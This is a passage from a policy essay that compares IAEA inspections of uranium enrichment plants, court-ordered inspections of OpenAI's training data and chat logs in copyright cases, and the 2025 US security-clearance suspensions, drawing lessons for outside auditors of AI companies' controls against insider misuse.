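Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium-235, receives 12,000 kg and ships out 11,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the inspectors find only 590 kg, then 10 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, or the scales and detectors may have been slightly off.

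The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, the target is 25 kg within a month. Either amount is roughly what a country would need to make one bomb. Even very good measurements have errors, which grow with the size of the plant. *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) estimates these errors for five sizes of plant, assuming a measurement error of 0.2%. The IAEA sets its alarm at three times the standard error to avoid false accusations.

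| Plant capacity (tonnes of separative work a year, the industry's measure of enrichment) | Standard error of the yearly balance (kg of uranium-235) | Alarm level (kg of uranium-235) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 78 |
| 3,000 | 76 | 228 |
| 6,000 | 152 | 456 |
| 9,000 | 220 | 660 |

An operator who took exactly the alarm amount would have a 50% chance of getting caught. In a small plant this is close to the IAEA's target, but in a plant with a capacity of 6,000 tonnes the operator could take several bombs' worth of low-enriched uranium and still hope to pass it off as measurement error. Capenhurst had a capacity of 5,000 tonnes by 2010, and Almelo 4,400. Durst and colleagues say inspectors may ask for extra checks without waiting for the alarm, once the unexplained amount approaches 75 kg. These checks include measurements of uranium stuck in the hall's pipes.

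### Inside the hall

The visits to the hall are meant to catch an operator who reconnects some cascades and makes a small amount of bomb material, which the yearly balance is too slow and imprecise to detect. According to Boyer's slides, inspectors make 4 to 12 visits a year at plants below 1,000 tonnes, and the operator must let them in within two hours of a request. Some visits take place during planned inspections, and others are unannounced.

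The inspectors follow a route the IAEA and the plant's government have agreed in advance. They look for pipes that don't match the declared design, and for equipment or cylinders that would let someone feed in uranium or take it out inside the hall. Two hours gives the staff time to put away sensitive papers, but probably not to restore a cascade they have rebuilt.

Inspectors also measure the gas in the pipes, but their instrument shows only whether the enrichment is below 20%. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* explains that the project recommended this "go/no-go" test. An exact figure could help a competitor work out how well the centrifuges perform, and inspectors don't need one because anything under 20% counts as low-enriched.

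The negotiators had considered keeping inspectors out altogether. In an American paper for the project, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) examined 290 combinations of instruments, locations and rules for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. In one approach, the inspector would wait outside while plant staff carried a sealed instrument around the hall. The inspector would then need a way to know where the instrument was and whether the staff were using it properly, which Gordon and colleagues doubted was practicable. A person walking through the hall could also see whether someone had altered the pipes.

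Gordon and colleagues wrote that access to the cascade hall helps inspectors detect the production of highly enriched uranium, because the operator has to change the cascades or withdraw the material somewhere. It does not help them detect extra uranium being enriched to the normal level, because the machines look the same as on any other day.

Since the 1990s inspectors have also wiped surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory checks for tiny particles of highly enriched uranium. These particles can show that an operator made the material even after he has removed it and put the pipes back as they were.

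### The uranium that nobody declared

The scheme left a large gap. *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009), a paper from Los Alamos and the IAEA, points out that it covered over-enrichment and the theft of declared uranium, but not "undeclared feed". An operator could bring in uranium that inspectors had never seen, enrich it to the ordinary 3 to 5%, and take it away. The books would balance, because neither the extra feed nor the extra product was in them. The test in the hall would show low-enriched uranium, as usual. A second, secret plant could then enrich the extra product to 90% with much less work than starting from natural uranium.

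The gap may result partly from the negotiators' disagreement over undeclared material, although Boyer's teams don't explain it in their papers.

| Way of cheating | What might detect it | What might still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Making highly enriched uranium in the declared hall | Visits to the hall, the yes-or-no test and, later, surface wipes | Brief misuse between visits that leaves no trace |
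| Taking declared uranium | Weighing, sampling, seals and the yearly balance | Amounts within the measurement error |
| Enriching undeclared uranium to the normal level | Random inspections and prompt declarations, added later | Cylinders that come and go between inspections |
| Running a secret plant elsewhere | Neither part of the 1983 scheme | A plant that nobody has reported or suspects |

The IAEA addressed undeclared feed with a "mailbox" system, in which the operator promptly files an electronic record of each cylinder's movements before knowing when inspectors will come. Inspectors then arrive at random and compare the cylinders on site with the record. A trial at Urenco's plant in Gronau, Germany, showed that this could work. Boyer and Swinhoe's team also wanted permanent monitors on the main pipes to track all the uranium entering and leaving the cascades without revealing the operator's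 secrets. In 2024 Urenco and its partners turned a disused enrichment plant into a centre for testing such equipment and training the people who use it.

There seems to be no public case of an IAEA inspector passing a centrifuge design to another country in four decades of visits. This is fairly reassuring, although a government that discovered such a leak might keep it quiet.

### Choosing inspectors and protecting what they learn

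The IAEA lets countries reject its proposed inspectors instead of giving those inspectors a national security clearance. It sends the country each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the country can object without proving that the person has done anything wrong. The IAEA then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, its director general can take the matter to the Board of Governors, the group of member countries that oversees the IAEA. Governments must also answer proposals and issue visas in good time, according to NNSA's *Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement (CSA) with Modified Small Quantities Protocol (mSQP) Basics* (2020), an American guide for countries with little nuclear material.

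A government can abuse its right to reject inspectors by removing the best ones. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the country had removed about a third of the most experienced group assigned to it. Iran was within its formal rights, but the inspectors who remained had less experience of its centrifuge plants.

Inspectors may pass what they learn only to the IAEA staff who need it and, where necessary, to the Board. The protocol in UK Government (2024) requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". The most sensitive papers can stay at the plant. Durst and colleagues describe drawings and photographs kept in a secured enclosure that both the IAEA and the national authorities seal, so neither can open it without the other noticing. Inspectors can return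 to the drawings without taking copies to Vienna.

The public learns very little about any particular plant. Each year the IAEA publishes conclusions for groups of countries, for example, that all their declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It sends the fuller report behind these conclusions to member governments.

### Managed access

Routine inspections could miss undeclared work, which was a more serious weakness than measurement error. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment program while passing routine IAEA inspections of its declared sites. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more kinds of places and look for undeclared work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the protocol can also cut the notice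 for access at declared sites from 24 hours to two.

Inspecting more places put more secrets at risk, including some that had nothing to do with uranium, so the protocol lets a country ask for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. The country can ask for this to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon, or for safety and security. Its staff might cover equipment, switch off screens, remove papers or keep inspectors to a fixed route. But the limits must still let inspectors get credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

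If inspectors wanted to check a missile factory for a hidden centrifuge workshop, the factory could reasonably cover its missile parts with sheets. But a centrifuge is only one to three metres tall, so a sheet could hide one too. The inspectors might then ask to wipe the floor nearby to test for uranium, or to look under a few sheets they choose. If the factory refused every alternative, it would go beyond what managed access permits.

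No one on site can settle a dispute between the inspectors and the government over limits on access. Inspectors who think the limits are too tight can only report this to the IAEA, whose Board can press the government or refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Managed access therefore works best with governments that want the inspectors to reach a conclusion.

Brazil, which has not signed the protocol, made a similar bargain. It put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant, which protected their design, and in 2004 it agreed to let inspectors examine the surrounding pipes and valves to check where the uranium went.

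### Accusations of spying

Inspectors can also learn information useful to a foreign army. The best-supported case is Iraq in the 1990s, though it mostly concerns the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) rather than the IAEA. UNSCOM looked for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while an IAEA team handled the nuclear work. UNSCOM had very broad search powers and relied on governments to lend it staff, equipment and intelligence.

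UNSCOM eavesdropped on Iraqi communications, with help from Western governments, to find out where Iraq was hiding weapons, a purpose connected to its job. In January 1999, however, unnamed American officials told the New York Times that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Two months later the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had fitted UNSCOM's monitoring equipment with devices to intercept Iraqi military messages without telling UNSCOM. Rolf Ekéus, who led the commission until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States had tried to use inspections to learn Saddam Hussein's movements.

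So Iraq's complaint was partly true, even though Iraq had hidden weapons programs and had strong reason to discredit the inspectors. The evidence does not show that most inspectors were spies. Iraq alleged that the inspections helped the United States and Britain choose targets for their December 1998 bombing, but no one has publicly established how much they contributed. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999, it made the new inspectors UN employees instead of staff on loan from their governments.

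Iran makes similar accusations against the IAEA itself. In November 2026 its atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi of relaying information to Iran's enemies, according to *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) by Cuba's state news agency, Prensa Latina. A spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry made the narrower complaint that IAEA reports were repeatedly and intentionally leaked to Western media before their official release, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

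The narrower complaint has some basis. In June 2026, Space War carried an AFP story, *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, describing a confidential IAEA report on Iran that AFP had seen. But these reports go to the governments on the Board, any of which could have leaked one, and a newsroom getting an early copy is very different from an inspector handing over centrifuge designs. Nobody seems to have established that the leaks were IAEA policy or that Grossi passed secrets to Iran's enemies.

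Iran's suspicion is understandable. It had shown inspectors many of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026. But Western intelligence agencies had their own sources, and knew about the underground plant at Fordow before Iran declared it to the IAEA in 2009.

The accusations also help Iran justify keeping inspectors out. In a June report, the IAEA called its lack of access a "proliferation concern", and on 30 November Eslami was still rejecting the agency's demands to inspect and seeking condemnation of the strikes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

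## OpenAI's inspection rooms for training data in copyright cases

An American judge can order a company to show its secrets to the people suing it, and can punish the company if it refuses. Judges have used this power on AI companies since 2024. In copyright cases, OpenAI has had to let the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts search its training data in a secure room in San Francisco.

Authors and newspapers say that OpenAI copied their work without permission into its training data, the text from which its models learn. The data is the best evidence of whether they are right. In another copyright case, Thomson Reuters won an infringement ruling against the AI company Ross Intelligence because the court could see the copied work in Ross's training data. OpenAI's data is also a trade secret. The law firm Sterne Kessler writes that AI companies spend up to tens of millions of dollars collecting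 and organising training data, and that disclosing it could hurt them competitively.

### What the inspectors had to agree to

In September 2024, OpenAI agreed to terms for an inspection of its training data in Tremblay v. OpenAI, a California lawsuit brought by authors including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman. Futurism, a technology news site, called this the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view the data. A magistrate judge adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The authors' representatives would work in a secure room on a computer without internet access. They would have to show identification and sign a visitor's log and a non-disclosure agreement, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024).

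Lawyers in patent cases have long read the other side's source code in much the same way. Sterne Kessler says most protocols for training data mirror those for source code, and that other cases have borrowed the Tremblay version. On 4 October 2024, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang approved very similar rules for The New York Times and the Daily News in a public order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024).

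Under that order, the newspapers could send only people the court already allowed to see material marked for attorneys' eyes only. Each had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to receive their names five business days before their first visit. On each day they visited, they showed government photo identification and signed in and out.

Inside the room, they used a laptop connected only to the computer that held the data. OpenAI had to supply a guide to the files and someone to help with technical problems. The newspapers could ask seven days ahead to use their own software, and OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse. OpenAI also had to make a reasonable effort to let long searches run overnight.

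The inspectors could not bring phones, cameras or drives into the room. They typed notes on a separate computer and could record file names, numbers of hits and match scores, but not the data itself. They could not encrypt the notes, and at the end of the day they copied them onto their own device while OpenAI watched. OpenAI could also watch them work, but only from outside the room and only to check for copying. It had to provide an unmonitored room nearby, with internet access, where they could talk.

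To take an extract away, an inspector put it in a folder named "Print Request", with the file name and line numbers. OpenAI then had seven business days to supply a copy or object that the request was excessive or unjustified. If the two sides could not settle an objection by talking, the judge decided. That is fairer than letting the company decide, as Illinois does with redactions. But in an audit of insider controls, the request would give an implicated executive those seven days to prepare an explanation.

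### Vetting without a government

A second order, the *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), covers source code. Wang signed it in March 2025 for parallel cases that the Authors Guild and other writers had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. It lets each side send its outside lawyers and up to three outside experts to read the other's code.

Lawyers who hire an expert must first investigate whether the expert has worked for the company whose secrets the expert will see, has worked for or advised any of its direct competitors, or expects to do either. A direct competitor is any company that develops AI to sell or offer to the public. If none of these apply, the lawyers sign a declaration that the expert passed. If the expert fails, the lawyers can still propose them by giving the company the expert's name and the reasons, and the company has ten days to ask the court to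 block the expert.

For an AI company worried about rivals, this test is more useful than a security clearance because it checks directly for commercial ties. It would address much of CCIA Europe's concern about experts who carry secrets from one company to another. But many of the people who best understand these systems have worked for an AI company, so a strict version would leave few candidates. It also wouldn't catch an expert who was in debt or under pressure from a foreign government, whereas a clearance investigation might.

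Anyone who wilfully breaks the order risks punishment for contempt of court, a stronger penalty than a contract alone could provide. Someone who discloses material by accident must tell its owner at once in writing and try to get every copy back. Within 60 days of the end of the case, each side must return or destroy the other's material and certify that it has, and the duty of secrecy continues after that.

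Anthropic accepted similar terms in February 2025, in a case brought by the author Andrea Bartz and others. The terms, set out in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code* (2025), cover code and training data together.

| Rule | OpenAI's training data | OpenAI's and Microsoft's source code | Anthropic's training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | OpenAI's San Francisco offices, or a secure place it chooses | Offices of the code's owner or its lawyers, or another agreed place | Anthropic's San Francisco offices, or a secure place it chooses |
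| Notice of who is coming | Five business days | Five business days | Three days |
| Notice for extra software | Seven days | Seven days | Five days |
| Copies | "Reasonable and limited" portions | A reasonable number of pages, at most 50 in a row | "Reasonable" portions |
| Company's time to answer a request for copies | Seven business days | Five business days | Five business days |

Anthropic's version also explicitly bars its lawyers from reviewing the inspectors' notes. OpenAI's order for training data has only a general provision that inspectors don't give up their legal protection by saving notes on the computer. An auditor who suspects someone inside the company would want the explicit ban, and preferably encryption.

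### Slow searches and lost files

A modern training set, unlike a program's code, is too large for anyone to read. Sterne Kessler compares the roughly 100 million lines of code in Facebook's app with the 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, that Meta used to train Llama 3. Inspectors have to search the data instead, so they depend on the speed of the computer and the tools the company allows. In the Tremblay case, the authors suing OpenAI cancelled a search of one dataset for a single work because it was going to take more than six hours.

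In January 2025 the California court ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a complete dataset it had used to train GPT-4. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), another law firm's note, says OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more. OpenAI argued that handing over everything would be burdensome and put the data on a less secure system. The authors replied that the smaller set would miss some of the copying and that the full set would save time. The judge agreed with the authors but kept the dataset's size and technical details secret. Both sides also had to file a new plan, likewise secret, for protecting the dataset from hackers.

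Within four months of agreeing to a reading room, OpenAI had to allow one of its datasets out of the room, which an AI company could reasonably take as a warning. Better search tools in the room might have weakened the authors' argument for taking the data away.

In the parallel New York case, the newspapers began searching at the start of November 2024. Their account comes mostly from News Plaintiffs (2026), a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, so it is one-sided, but the motion cites letters they sent the court at the time. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had supplied in advance and shut down searches that were still running. Lawyers and experts had to fly across the country to use the room because neither of the law firms for the Times and the Daily News had an office in San Francisco.

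On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased all the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI had set up for the newspapers. By then the newspapers' lawyers and experts had been searching for two weeks, and by their count had spent more than 150 hours, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the way it had been organised. The newspapers lost a week's worth of results, according to *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024). Their lawyers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had asked for, and said there was no reason to think any files were lost.

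The erasure was more likely accidental than deliberate, since OpenAI gained little from it and the original training data could still be searched again. But the inspectors could do nothing to prevent it, because they worked on OpenAI's machines and could not take their results away to back them up. The loss was obvious immediately, unlike the CIA's secret removal of documents.

After the erasure, the newspapers told the court that OpenAI was best placed to search its own data. The two sides spent another three months negotiating which searches OpenAI would run.

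OpenAI also proposed capping tests of the models themselves at $15,000 worth of queries. The New York Times estimated that it needed $800,000 worth, though it had an interest in asking for a high figure. It is unclear how they settled this. A court can rule on such a dispute, but in a voluntary audit, the auditor and the company would need to agree on a budget before starting. Otherwise, the company could grant access but make it too expensive to use.

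### Whether OpenAI could have searched the data itself

At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that OpenAI had no tools to search the training data efficiently, and that a search would take either side a very long time. Wang accepted this and ordered the secure room partly for that reason.

The publishers now say it was false. In April 2026 they questioned an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, a second time, after Wang had found him poorly prepared for the first session. They allege his answers revealed search tools that OpenAI had already used to look for their content, some of them from an internal effort called Project Giraffe. In July they asked the court for penalties. The Times's lead lawyer said OpenAI had "lied" to the newspaper, the public and the court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*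 (2026).

OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI had said in 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers were asking for. The court doesn't seem to have ruled on the motion yet, and outsiders can't easily judge it, because the public version blacks out most of what Monaco said.

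If the publishers are right, their experts spent weeks in a locked room doing work that OpenAI's own staff could have done much better. An auditor of an AI company could guard against this by asking at the start for a written list of every tool the company's security staff use to search and monitor its systems, and then using the same tools.

### The chat logs

The publishers also wanted records of ChatGPT's answers to users, to see how often it repeated their articles. These records are the closest thing in the copyright cases to the logs an auditor of insider controls would need, though they cover customers' activity rather than employees'.

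The first difficulty was preserving the output logs. OpenAI routinely deleted some conversations, including those that users had asked it to delete. In May 2025, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered it to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where privacy laws might require deletion. The publishers say that OpenAI kept deleting logs anyway, and in February 2026 Wang told the parties that OpenAI's compliance was still at issue. An audit of insider controls would need a similar freeze on deletion, starting before the company knew which period the auditor would choose. If the company deleted its logs every 30 days, the auditor couldn't use them to check what an executive had done months earlier.

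The publishers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the relevant ones. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) suggested finding these by matching short runs of words. Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. An AI auditor should also insist on the whole log for the period she is checking, because if the company gave her only the records containing suspicious words, she would miss a secret project that an executive had given an ordinary name.

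This time OpenAI objected by citing its users' privacy, a better reason than protecting itself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang held that removing identifying details, together with the protective order, was enough to protect that privacy. OpenAI told Ars Technica that the publishers could search the logs but not copy or print anything that wasn't directly relevant.

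In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Heavy redaction would do even more harm in an insider audit, where the auditor has to know whether the person who requested a change also approved it. The company could replace each person's name with the same code throughout the logs. The auditor could then follow one person's actions without learning the person's name until she had grounds to ask for it.

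Both sides have searched the sample but disagree about what it shows. OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases in which ChatGPT reproduced text word for word, or about one in 830,000 conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample. They say OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had chosen, because it had deleted some and made errors in processing others. They also say the replacements made copying look rarer. A sample settles little unless it is random and complete, and OpenAI controlled both because it held the records.

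### What a voluntary auditor would lack

The publishers got this far because Judge Wang repeatedly ordered OpenAI to comply. They count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences over these disputes. In October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal Slack messages and emails, rejecting most of its claims that they were confidential legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). In March 2026 she ordered it to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's private journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

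An executive's journal could be the most useful document in a case of suspected misuse by that executive, but no company would volunteer it. An auditor without legal powers can ask for the journal. If the company refuses, she can withhold her approval and say why, provided that her contract lets her. Withholding approval puts some pressure on the company if customers, insurers or a regulator expect it to pass the audit, but very little if the audit is optional and the company can hire another auditor.

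Courts also limit what they order AI companies to disclose. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge refused to make Meta produce its raw data because it far exceeded what Meta had used in training, though he let the authors have datasets used in later training. In September 2026 another magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic give evidence in three copyright cases against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026).

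Some companies have found ways to let opponents check whether particular works are in their training data without showing them much of it. The AI music company Udio let record labels run Audible Magic, a program that recognises songs, over its training audio. Sterne Kessler suggests that a company could also give its opponents an index of digital fingerprints to compare with their own works. Checks like these suit narrow questions, but they would not help an AI auditor discover a way around the controls that nobody had thought to ask about.

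An auditor paid by the company also has less reason than the publishers' experts did to spend three months arguing about search software. The experts worked for publishers who wanted to find wrongdoing and whose lawyers challenged nearly every refusal.

Apparently no one has publicly reported a leak of training data or code from these rooms. OpenAI and its opponents have fought over almost everything else in public, so a known leak would probably have appeared in a court filing. This is good evidence that hostile outsiders can inspect an AI company's trade secrets without leaking them. It is weaker evidence that they could do the same with security architecture, because the experts were not examining it, and it would be hard to prove in court who had leaked a detail that an auditor memorized.

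The courts were also slow. The Times sued in December 2023 and asked for the evidence two months later, but its experts did not start searching until November 2024. Two years after that, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's use of their work was lawful, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Such delays are tolerable when checking what a company copied years ago, but not when checking controls that may change within months.

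## The clearance suspensions of 2025 and who decides which auditors may enter

In the copyright cases, a judge had final authority over who could enter OpenAI's reading room. If AI auditors needed a US security clearance, the president and the officials under him would decide instead, and courts could do little to overrule them. In 2025 Donald Trump used this power against law firms and a cybersecurity company whose staff or clients had opposed him.

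### Who can get a clearance

Anyone applying for a clearance needs a federal agency, or a company that already has a facility clearance, to sponsor them for work that requires secret material. An auditing firm with no classified contracts would need an agency to sponsor it, and an agency that disliked the firm could decline.

DCSA, the Pentagon agency that inspects contractors, also investigates most applicants for security clearances, though the CIA and a few other agencies run their own checks. In its first four years, DCSA spent $1.2 to $1.3 billion a year vetting people, more than ten times what it spent inspecting companies, according to GAO. Even so, a top-secret clearance took about eight months in early 2025. An audit firm that lost its only cleared specialist might need most of a year to replace her.

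Only US citizens can get a security clearance. The government can grant a "limited access authorization" to a foreigner with a rare skill that a particular contract urgently needs, but it never covers top secret information and is limited to information that the person's own country could receive. Many people who understand AI companies' systems well are not US citizens, so the rule would shrink an already small pool of auditors.

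Before officials take away a contractor employee's clearance, they normally give the employee written reasons, such as debts or undisclosed foreign contacts, and a chance to argue the case before an administrative judge. But they can suspend access at once and give the reasons later.

In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court limited what judges can do about these decisions. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to a board that hears federal employees' complaints. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not examine whether the Navy had judged him correctly. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the officials responsible for a secret can best predict who might betray it.

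Egan did not claim that the Navy had punished him for his opinions. Judges have found such claims harder to decide. Later in 1988 the Supreme Court let a gay man whom the CIA had dismissed bring constitutional claims against the agency. But in 2024, in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court in Washington rejected a challenge by an FBI employee who had lost his clearance after failing three lie-detector tests. Lee attributed the revocation to his race, national origin and protected speech, but the court treated it as a matter for the executive.

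### Whom the White House suspended

Trump issued the first order on 25 February 2025. He told the intelligence agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the prosecutor who had brought two criminal cases against Trump. The table lists the main orders that followed.

| Target | Date in 2025 | What the president objected to | What happened next |
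|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March | Its work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and its diversity policies | A judge blocked the order in May |
| Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers | March | His access, which Trump said was no longer in the national interest | A judge restored his clearance in December |
| Jenner & Block | 25 March | Its choice of cases, and a former Trump investigator it had employed | A judge blocked the order in May |
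| WilmerHale | 27 March | Its ties to Robert Mueller, who had investigated Trump's 2016 campaign | A judge blocked the order in May |
| Susman Godfrey | April | Its clients and causes, including election cases | A judge blocked the order in June |
| SentinelOne | 9 April | Its employment of Chris Krebs | Krebs resigned a week later |

Besides suspending clearances, the orders against the four law firms restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials and made government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. A fifth firm, Paul Weiss, got Trump to withdraw a similar order within a week by promising $40 million of free legal work for causes that both sides supported.

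SentinelOne, which sells software that detects computer break-ins, is the closest of these to an AI audit firm. Krebs had run the government's civilian cyber defence agency until 2020, when he angered Trump by refusing to support the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the election, according to Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne* (2025). Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and suspended those of his colleagues at SentinelOne until officials had reviewed them. Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* reported SentinelOne's reply that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it would cooperate. Most of the cybersecurity industry kept quiet. Krebs told his colleagues, "this is my fight, not the company's", and left, according to The Record's *Chris Krebs*.

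### The reasons and the rulings

The administration described the orders as a response to misconduct. In the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump accused government officials of pressing social media companies to suppress conservative opinions. He called Perkins Coie "dishonest and dangerous" and argued, in a passage quoted in *Jenner & Block v. DOJ* (2025), that major law firms "take actions that threaten public safety and national security". A White House spokesman told The Blaze that a president's clearance decisions fall "well outside the judiciary's authority".

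Critics, including the judges who heard the law firms' cases, saw the suspensions as retaliation. Judge Beryl Howell (2025) wrote in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* that no earlier president had issued such an order against a prominent law firm. The critics have the better argument about motive, because a genuine security review would look at each person's conduct, and Trump suspended whole groups of people because of whom their employers had hired or represented.

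In March 2025 a judge blocked parts of the WilmerHale order but left the clearance suspensions in place because he considered them a matter for the executive, according to JURIST's *US federal court partially blocks Trump order targeting prominent law firm* (2025). Howell's first order for Perkins Coie covered contracts, hiring and access to buildings, but not clearances. By June, however, every court that had ruled on a challenge to one of these orders had permanently blocked it in full, including the clearance suspensions, as Judge Loren AliKhan noted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025).

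The government appealed. In March 2026 it asked to drop the appeals but changed its mind the next day. In April it urged the appeals court to review each section of the orders individually and let some stand even if it blocked others, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. Three judges heard arguments in May. The government's lawyer told them courts have no authority to review security clearances, and the judges questioned the national security reasoning behind the orders, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* reported. In July 2026 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a public case file, still listed the dispute as ongoing.

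The government has a stronger case on clearances than its four defeats suggest. James Pearce, a lawyer who followed the hearing, told reporters that reviving the clearance provisions was one of the government's best chances of winning something, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The appeals court could uphold every other part of the rulings and still decide, following Egan and Lee, that it cannot review the suspensions.

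Zaid's case is the most useful guide for an individual auditor, because it was almost entirely about his clearance. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that officials may not use their power to punish people for speech. The government restored the clearance in January 2026 but said its intelligence agencies might try to revoke it again for new reasons, according to Foretek's *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (2026). In February, the government asked the appeals court to reverse the ruling.

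### What a president could do to an audit

Some audits of insider-misuse controls would look for people using AI to gain or keep political power, who may work in the government as well as at the company. Suppose an auditor finds that an AI company's chief executive has secretly given presidential aides a model without safeguards, and that they are using it to draw up files on journalists. If the law requires the auditor to have a clearance, the president can stop her work the same day by suspending it. He can say that her access is no longer in the national interest, without mentioning the audit.

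She could sue and might well win, but probably too late. Zaid sued on 5 May 2025 and won on 23 December, more than seven months later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. A three-month audit would be over by then, and the company might have deleted the logs.

A president could also force out the auditor without touching her own clearance. He could suspend her colleagues' clearances, as President Trump did at SentinelOne, and wait for the firm to decide that keeping her did it too much harm. Other firms might then learn not to hire people with a record of criticising the government. This would require no order against those people, so the public might never notice.

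The events of 2025 don't prove that this would happen. The orders targeted lawyers and a security company, and none of them is publicly known to have been inspecting an AI company at the time. Suspending an auditor during an investigation would also look suspicious, which might deter a president who cared about appearances. But the danger isn't limited to Trump. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, after he opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The government did not annul that decision until 2022.

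Auditors may need a clearance to see some of the evidence. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). If officials misused a model on a classified network, only people the government had cleared could read the logs there. The government would therefore have the most control over auditors in the cases where it was most likely to be involved in the misuse.

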